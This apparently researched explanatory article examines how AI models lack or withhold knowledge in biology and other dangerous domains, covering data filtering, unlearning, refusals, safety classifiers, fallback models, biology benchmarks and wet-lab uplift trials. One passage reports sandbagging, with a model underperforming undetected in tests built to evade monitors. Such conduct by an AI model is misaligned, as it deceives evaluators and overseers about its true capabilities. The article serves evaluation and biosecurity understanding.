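# Knowledge gaps and undisclosed restrictions in AI systems' expertise on biology and other dangerous domains

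## How an AI system can lack knowledge or hold it back

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Some of what they learn about biology, chemistry, nuclear physics and computer security could help someone do serious harm, so their developers restrict the answers the models give the public. The models also make mistakes, in these fields as in others. Outsiders can't always tell a restriction from a mistake, which makes it hard to judge how dangerous or useful a model is.

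A user might ask an AI model a harmless question, such as why measles vaccine must stay cold. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, and warmth destroys the virus's ability to infect cells, without which the vaccine produces no immunity. The model may give that answer, or it may state with full confidence, but wrongly, that the cold stops bacteria growing in the vial. It may say something vague about following the manufacturer's storage instructions, or decline because the question concerns the handling of a live virus. The user may also get a good answer from a different, weaker model than the one they chose. A refusal shows that some safeguard was at work, though not which one. A vague answer is weaker evidence of its cause, since ignorance, a cautious habit from training and deliberate weakening by the developer could all produce it.

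A *knowledge gap* is information that a model lacks or gets wrong, regardless of what its developer allows it to answer. A *restriction* is any measure by the developer that keeps a model from giving an answer it otherwise could.

### From the training data to the reply

The simplest and earliest cause of a knowledge gap is that the material was never in the text from which the model learned. Much laboratory skill is missing for this reason, because it is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the visual cues that tell a scientist how a reaction is progressing and the parts of a protocol that nobody puts on paper. A model with such a gap usually still writes a fluent reply, and whether the user gets any warning depends on the model's *calibration*,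 the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. In an analysis for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, Rodriguez and colleagues went through transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models frequently gave the participants incorrect advice.

However, a model that makes an error may still have the relevant knowledge. Researchers use the term *hidden knowledge* for knowledge that they can detect inside a model but that does not reliably appear in its answers.

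A developer may deliberately remove hazardous text from the training data before training begins so that the model never learns it, a practice called *data filtering*. For the user, the effect is the same as if the text had never existed, and public documents do not always show whether it was filtered out. In the training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI mentions a filtering pipeline and names one purpose for it, reducing personal information. A reader of that section cannot tell whether the pipeline also removes papers on dangerous pathogens.

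In *unlearning*, the developer trains a model further to remove knowledge it already has. Experiments are needed to determine how much knowledge this removes, since a model may stop giving an answer but still be able to produce it. Filtering and unlearning do not fit neatly into the division between gaps and restrictions. The developer chooses to use them, as with a restriction, but when they work, the model has a true knowledge gap, and switching off a safeguard cannot restore the answer.

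A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to share it. A *model refusal*, which the model itself writes, need not be blunt. OpenAI grades its models on "safe completions", replies that stay within its policies, and a reply can do that by staying general. The vague sentence about storage instructions could come from this training. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before their release, reports a more unusual variant in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version of that OpenAI model sometimes replaced the hazardous material in a request with a harmless stand-in and kept helping. The most direct way to find out what knowledge a refusing model has is to run a *safeguards-off version*, which lacks the refusals and classifiers and is normally available only to the developer and chosen testers.

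*Safety classifiers* are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that screen requests or answers and can stop them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff write rules that divide permitted from protected content, develop training data from those rules, and train the classifier on that data. They also leave a safety margin, so the classifier deliberately stops some questions that are very likely harmless. Some *false positives*, harmless requests that a safeguard treats as dangerous, are therefore intentional. A refusal imposed by the developer's filter is a *provider block*, whatever the model would have answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, web search results and files, so text that the user never typed can cause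 a block.

When a request is flagged and blocked, the system may pass it to a less capable model, which answers instead. This is called *fallback*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handles many biology questions this way. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. In the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to the model, a blocked request stops and returns a machine-readable reason unless the programmer has set up a fallback. Someone using another company's product built on Claude presumably sees whatever that company decides to show.

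A developer could also impose a *covert restriction*, weakening or changing an answer without telling the user at the time. The clearest published plan for one was outside biology. In the first version of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic announced measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. It wrote that these, unlike its biology measures, "will not be visible to the user", in a passage that a Hacker News commenter copied out. Anthropic later revised the card and replaced the hidden measure with a fallback like the others.

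Finally, a model may underperform on purpose without any developer having asked it to, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where staff pushed the model to evade their monitors. Those tests don't show whether the model ever sandbags unprompted, but the possibility makes test results harder to interpret. Small drops in scores have many more ordinary explanations, but when some biology scores fell slightly with GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, raised sandbagging as a worry in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He added that he cared more about the general problem than about those scores.

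| Cause | What the user sees | Who can know the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The material was never in the training data | A confident error, a vague answer or an admission of ignorance | The developer, by searching the training data |
| The developer filtered the material out | The same | The developer; outsiders only if it publishes the fact |
| The developer made the model unlearn it | The same | The developer; researchers who can examine or retrain the model may find traces |
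| The developer trained the model to refuse | A refusal in the model's own words, or a reply that stays general | The developer and testers with a safeguards-off version; the user can guess |
| A classifier blocked the request | A notice, or a reply that stops partway | The user learns of the block; only the developer can check what set it off |
| The request fell back to a weaker model | An answer, with a notice and label in some products | The developer, and the user where the product shows the switch |
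| The developer weakened the answer covertly | An ordinary-looking but poorer answer | The developer alone, unless it discloses the measure |
| The model underperformed on purpose | An ordinary-looking but poorer answer | Possibly nobody; researchers may infer it by comparing many results |

Developers hold more of this information than they show users. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June 2026, in which Claude writes a short assessment of a conversation right after replying. The assessment can include the category of possible harm and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses these assessments for monitoring and does not show them to users.

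### Dual-use knowledge, dangerous domains and uplift

Dangerous biology is hard to tell apart from ordinary biology, which makes developers' task harder. *Dual-use* describes knowledge or work that serves both legitimate research and the making of weapons. Anthropic gives mundane examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacist and someone with a cover story could ask about either in the same words.

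Most of the restrictions apply to four domains. The biological domain covers pathogens and toxins, the chemical domain covers poisonous agents and their manufacture, and the nuclear domain covers weapons design and the materials it requires. Developers often add radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The cyber domain covers finding and exploiting flaws in software. It differs from the others in practice because a model with access to a computer can carry out a cyberattack itself. Somebody has to do the laboratory work for a pathogen, so tacit knowledge matters much more in biology.

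Developers fear *uplift*, which means how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model that only repeats what any search engine finds gives no uplift, even if the information is alarming. To measure uplift, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. The size of any uplift depends on who the participants are and what the comparison group is allowed to use, so a result for novices does not carry over to trained virologists.

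### Why developers restrict, and where their thresholds stand

In 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons for being especially concerned about biology. The first is that a virus can spread far beyond its initial target. The second is that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available laboratory machines have lowered the material barriers that used to offer some protection, so know-how, which a model might supply, matters more. The company classed biological risks as low probability and high impact.

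Developers tie their protections to capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. Anthropic first added strong protections because of CB-1 with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out such help. By August 2026 it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to its definition in August 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reproduces passages from the model's system card that give some idea of the evidence. According to these passages, no report by the expert teams that worked with the models had so far scored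 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed it.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI applied the High level to its ChatGPT agent in 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice such help. Its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, are High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Both models are Critical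 in cybersecurity.

All of these decisions are precautionary. A company that classifies a model as High, or as past CB-1, has decided which protections to switch on. No one can tell from the label whether the model would answer a particular question correctly.

### What a model knows, what it will say and what a user receives

People who ask what a model "can do" in biology may be asking about the knowledge it contains, the answers it will give, or the answers a given user receives. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much these can differ for a single model. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model that differed only in their safeguards.

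The first variant with biology classifiers switched off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the score, so a member of the public who put the whole test to the released product could get far fewer correct answers.

The model's responses changed during testing. On one set of high-risk requests, the first variant without classifiers refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full public safeguards refused every request throughout, because the outer filters caught requests the model itself didn't refuse. Anyone who saw only the public configuration would therefore have missed the model's change from refusing almost none of these requests to refusing all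 of them.

How much help users get depends on who they are. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, which are stricter on Fable, the version for general use. Organisations can apply for the current Mythos through verification programmes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Giving vetted users a model with fewer restrictions in this way is called *trusted access*. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Newer models are not always more helpful. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted that the GPT-6.2 models, its most capable yet in cybersecurity,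 are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

A model's score can also depend on when it is tested. SecureBio regularly asks released models the same biology questions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.3% on 29 October 2026 on a set of benign and near-boundary questions that it ought to answer, and 56.7% a week later. Its refusal of hazardous questions barely changed. SecureBio traced the increase to a change in how often the outer filter intervened, so the higher score doesn't imply that the model had learned any biology.

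## Written tests against human experts

SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to examine two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It gave the newer version four written tests, at least ten times each, and compared its scores with those of human specialists. Written tests are quick and cheap, and anyone can compare a model's score with the previous model's. Interpreting the score is harder and depends a good deal on how the test works.

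### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what the researcher should do next. SecureBio wanted to measure troubleshooting because much of a virologist's skill lies in deciding what to do about an ambiguous result, often an image.

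SecureBio found many of its question writers at a virology conference. Writers needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. Drawing on their own laboratory work, 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited in a double-blind process. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with the help of web search. It also excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover routine laboratory techniques, so the VCT does not directly measure knowledge of weapons.

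Testers can ask for a free answer or offer a list of statements, from which the test-taker must pick all the correct ones to get the mark. In an invented example, much easier than a real question, a student finds that the nutrient liquid in a flask of ordinary cells has turned yellow and cloudy overnight. The statements are that (1) the liquid has become acidic, (2) bacteria have probably got in, (3) the cells have merely run out of room, (4) the student should check other flasks from the same session, and (5) fresh liquid will solve the problem. Statements 1, 2 and 4 are correct, and a student who ticks only 1 and 2 gets no mark.

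Guessing hardly helps in this format. A question with five statements has 32 possible combinations of ticks, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options. The chance depends on the number of statements.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the areas in which they claimed expertise. This favours the humans, since a specialist in one technique doesn't lose marks for knowing little about another. The model answers the whole test, and SecureBio compares its score with each expert's on the questions that expert received.

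In 2025, the expert virologists averaged 22.1%, though SecureBio's latest report puts the baseline at 21.6%. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own questions.

Because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly, virologists could average 22.1% while being right about most statements. Suppose that every question had five statements and that people judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get all five right 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the time. On the same assumptions, o3's 43.8% would correspond to being right about 85% of the statements. All-or-nothing marking can therefore turn a moderate difference in judgement into a score twice as high. These figures are rough, because real questions vary in length and the statements within each one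 are related.

SecureBio attributes the gap to how well the models identify expert consensus. Each answer key represents what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. Individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than SecureBio had expected, and the leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio concludes that the models' training data contains a strong record of what experts collectively think, and that the test picks up "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, the VCT compares one virologist with something closer to the combined knowledge of the field.

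### Scores since 2025

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, though this was unknown until SecureBio tested it later. Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next model. The highest figure comes from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, a safety and performance report by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI).

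| Model | Version or date | VCT score | Share of experts it outscored | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026, pre-release | 52.0% | All | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026, pre-release | About 54% | All | SecureBio |
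| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | August 2026, safeguards off | 67.4% | Not stated | SpaceXAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026, biology classifiers off | About 61% | Not stated | SecureBio |

The table does not establish that Grok 4.6 knows more virology than GPT-6.2 Astra. SpaceXAI ran the test itself and did not state in its model card whether the model wrote free answers or chose from a list, which could change the score considerably. Readers of such reports often need these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined which parts of the method developers included or left out in three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, those for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

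Small score differences mean little even when the tester is the same. Each of the 322 questions is worth about 0.3 percentage points, so Grok 4.6's lead over Grok 4.5, which scored 65.5%, amounts to about six questions. SpaceXAI calls the lead a small uptick. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score with a margin of 0.3 points either way, which seems to reflect how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. That margin can't reflect chance in which questions the writers submitted, and a new set of 322 equally hard questions could easily move a score near 60% by two or three points.

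The rise from 43.8% to above 60% is much too large to be explained by that kind of luck. But it hardly matters for comparisons with experts, because the models had outscored nearly all the virologists by 2025, and the VCT can't measure how far a model has surpassed them in terms a virologist would recognise.

### Other tests, and those on which experts led

SecureBio has built three more tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few viruses of particular concern. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the first and 64.7% on the second, beating every expert on both. World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. Test-takers write free-form answers, and a grader checks each one against a list of points it must include or must not include.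 GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, ahead of all the experts except one, who had answered only two questions.

World-Class Bio scores depend on test conditions. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5 rather than its 53.2% from April. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had been able to search the web while the models in the comparison had not. The corrected score is still below the 68% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra may know less rare biology, but different settings or a few more refusals could produce the same gap.

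The pattern on the VCT also appears on tests that SecureBio did not make. Lennart Justen, who also co-authored the VCT, compared 27 models on eight biology tests in 2025. The leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

Experts kept their lead longer on ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of questions about everyday laboratory research. In the open-ended version, the model reads a laboratory protocol containing errors and has to identify the most important one without answer options. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8%, behind experts at 54%. SpaceXAI reports far higher scores, 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6. The two companies may mark answers differently, and SpaceXAI gives no expert score, so not all of the difference can be counted as progress. Even so,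 experts have probably lost their lead. Oddly, the newer Grok did worse on this test but improved from 71.1% to 80.7% on LAB-Bench's practical multiple-choice questions. Changes this large in opposite directions are a reason not to treat either test as a measure of general laboratory skill.

Models do much worse on longer and messier tasks. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI and a company called Tacit Labs, argues that most biology tests consist of narrow knowledge questions, whereas real research problems are often ambiguous. The team had experts write 750 tasks meant to resemble research work. OpenAI's best model at the time failed 63.9% of the test, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*.

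Newer models have improved at research-like work but haven't mastered it. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations. Infobae reports that it scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by practising scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version. It succeeded at analysing genomic data on the first attempt 37.7% of the time, up from 16.7%. These are OpenAI's own results, with the largest reasoning budget it tried. The model had already far outscored specialists on shorter questions, so its remaining failures can't simply reflect a lack of textbook facts.

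### Predicting results that nobody has published

A model may answer a question correctly because it has learned the subject, or because the question and its answer were in its training data, which researchers call *contamination*. SecureBio's web-search check offers some protection, since a person with a search engine could not find the answers to the VCT's questions. But models are trained on far more text than a person can search in an afternoon, and a test is more likely to leak the longer it is used.

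One remedy is to ask about facts that were not public when the model was trained. OpenAI tried this with Bio-Probe, an experimental internal test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the system card's description of the test. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly. In each trial, the model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

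A model cannot memorise a result that has never been written down where its training data could include it. The design is weaker when academics discuss their work before publishing it, since a conference abstract or grant summary might hint at what a group expected to find. A model could also infer the answer from earlier papers, but that is the ability the test is meant to measure.

The small number of experiments limits what Bio-Probe can establish. If each experiment tested one hypothesis, and half of the hypotheses turned out to be correct, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time. A model would need 15 correct answers, or 71%, for its result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers provides more information about each case and tests the model's calibration, since a model that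 gives 95% to a false hypothesis scores worse than one that gives it 55%. But 21 cases from seven people are still a small sample of biology. Turner's account describes the design but doesn't give the score, so Bio-Probe is so far more useful as a template for better tests than as evidence about GPT-6.2.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about memorisation in its work on protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models design new proteins through reasoning and code, without using specialised biology software to generate the designs. OpenAI's research partner, Onava, made proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. In one task, the model had to find amino-acid sequences for three previously unpublished shapes, and 14 of 107 proteins attached, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron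 a cinco objetivos* (2026). For one shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI takes this as an indication that the model was not reciting a memorised answer, which is reasonable, since such an answer would be unlikely to come in two such different forms. However, all the data come from OpenAI, and other scientists have yet to review the study. In other parts of the study, specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose which candidates to make.

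SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 provide a much smaller piece of evidence. One of SecureBio's experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and asked it to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched a follow-up study that the researchers had carried out but not published, so the match is hard to explain by memory. However, this is a single case, and an expert judged the resemblance.

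### From a high score to expertise

Even without contamination, people and models take these tests under different conditions. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Infobae reports that, for a separate test of biological risk knowledge, OpenAI uses the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts. A virologist answers each question once, probably between other commitments, and loses nothing by being wrong. In the laboratory, the same person would look at the cells again, repeat a control and ask a colleague.

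The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the VCT recalls that as a doctoral student they, like other researchers, often took photographs and notebook pages to several colleagues before deciding what to do. This suggests that a small group of virologists who could confer would be a fairer comparison for a model trained on the whole field's writing. Such a group would probably score far above the 22.1% expert baseline, since the answer keys came from agreement among virologists. The baseline is good evidence of what one specialist can do alone, but weaker evidence of what a working laboratory knows.

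Free-text answers are less artificial than multiple choice, but someone has to mark them. RAND researchers have tried using another AI model to do this. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee et al., 2025) concluded that the automatic grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study and that the marking scheme still had unsolved problems, such as how to treat the order of steps. An answer with the right steps in the wrong order may be worthless in practice, but a grader that only looks for certain points could give it full marks.

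Answer keys can also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the experts' key, and began asking how to measure progress on subjects where experts are no longer a reliable standard. If the key were wrong on 5% of questions, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing the experts' mistakes.

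Disputed answer keys matter most when a test is close to *saturation*, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Some biology tests are already saturated. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 93.8% on BixBench, a test of computational biology, and about 90% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) looked for tasks that a new generation of models could do and the previous one could not. They found that many tasks no longer gave useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory are the most relevant to real-world risk. A test's average score can therefore hide the most important changes, because dozens of easy questions that every model answers correctly dilute a jump on the hard ones.

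Most of the disagreement, however, is about the difference between answering questions and doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. When the organisation's scientists worked with the model directly, they found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in computer-based tasks but sometimes made simple mistakes, such as misaligning lines of code. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would volunteer new ideas about biological threats. According to the card, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways. That fits SecureBio's reading of the VCT, since a model could be excellent at identifying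 what the field agrees on but poor at going beyond it.

Other testers of the same model got more impressive results. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Once the run had started, the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without guidance. thezvi notes that Sequitur found large improvements. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. The test measures planning over a long task, which the VCT does not, but it leaves out physical problems such as samples spilling or dying.

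In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner reviews hundreds of papers and examines what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence. On this view, a VCT score is one input to such an estimate, which would also have to include who is using the model, what equipment they have, and whether they can carry out its advice.

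Developers already make this kind of judgement when they interpret their own scores. Grok 4.6's 67.4% is about three times the expert baseline, but SpaceXAI concluded that the model's results on dual-use knowledge were below the company's safety thresholds and indicated only limited practical uplift for someone already trained. That may well be correct, but it means a model can outscore virologists and still be judged to provide limited uplift. The threshold, which the company sets for itself, determines which of these findings has consequences.

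*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues, against the sceptics, that poor tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. It uses the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, along with past efforts to document virus production, to identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words. If the paper is right, text can convey more of the necessary skill than biologists tend to assume. But its main example comes from chemistry, and growing a virus may depend more on manual skill and trained observation.

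SecureBio takes a position close to theirs on tacit knowledge, arguing that advice which is tacit for any individual expert often exists in scattered pieces across papers, patents and online forums, and that a model can assemble it. It also answers the objection that only a trained person would know enough to ask a VCT question. Manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, it says, and the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to get stuck without experienced help. SecureBio concedes that the objection is partly correct, but its reply leaves out that a beginner at the bench has to notice which detail matters, describe it accurately and recognise when the advice is wrong. The VCT cannot show whether a beginner could do this, because its questions come with the relevant details already selected, and often with a usable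 image.

Almost all of the VCT experts SecureBio asked expected that a model that performed as well as they did would make them much more productive. But none of those asked said they currently used language models in their work.

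## Trials in which people use the models

Researchers test whether beginners can use a model's expertise by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do the same work. The results depend on the users' questions and judgement as well as on the model's knowledge.

### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most technically confident might all pick the model, and their success would look like uplift. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly across the groups. The control group gets only the internet, and researchers now have to work quite hard to keep that group from using AI, since search engines show AI-written overviews above their results.

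Deciding what to measure is harder. Counting how many people complete the task comes closest to measuring real-world risk, but if almost everyone fails, researchers learn little about the difference between the groups. Measuring partial progress produces more data, although someone who gets halfway through has no usable result. Researchers often register their main outcome in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever comparison looks best.

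Researchers often express the result as a *risk ratio*, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 2 means the model group succeeded twice as often. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If few people succeed, this range will be wide even in a trial with many participants.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten people with little or no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with an AI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pilot was so small that it could have missed a large benefit. If each group had five people, one group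 would have needed four more successes than the other to reach significance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they weren't a cross-section of the public.

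Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to a group. The 76 people in the control group could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but could not post questions or use AI. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The models ran without safety classifiers, but they could still refuse requests themselves.

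Participants did five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The team chose a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The last task was measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

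Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them didn't know which came from people with access to models. After the study, the team lowered the success threshold for the virus task to a fifth of its original value because of constraints on the materials it had supplied. It did this before learning who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

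Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). This was the preregistered main outcome, and the difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Active Site notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change the result when so few succeed. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher rate, at 7.8%.

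The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but still underestimated how hard the work would be. They could still have been right about how much models help, because their figures imply a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

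### What the estimate of 1.4 allows

Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is less reliable, because leaving people out can undo the balance that random assignment created. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

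Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to a language model would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies in that range. The main result's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence, since the two intervals were calculated differently and describe different quantities.

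If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, a factor of 1.42 would raise this to about 28%, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 15% and 52%. Models could therefore make novices somewhat worse, make no difference, or more than double their success rate, with an estimated 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. A tripling looks unlikely, but only for these novices, this kind of task and models from mid-2025. The estimate also deserves less weight than a result planned in advance, because the team made it after seeing that its main comparison had too few successes.

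The statistical model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This doesn't suggest that the advantage on each task multiplies over the sequence, since a factor of 1.42 applied three times would come to almost 2.9.

The team also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. The models seem to have been most useful for getting people started, for example by helping them understand a task and request their first materials sooner. That could matter outside a trial, where people can keep going after eight weeks. But people with models chose the right materials about as often as those without, and starting sooner with the wrong materials helps little.

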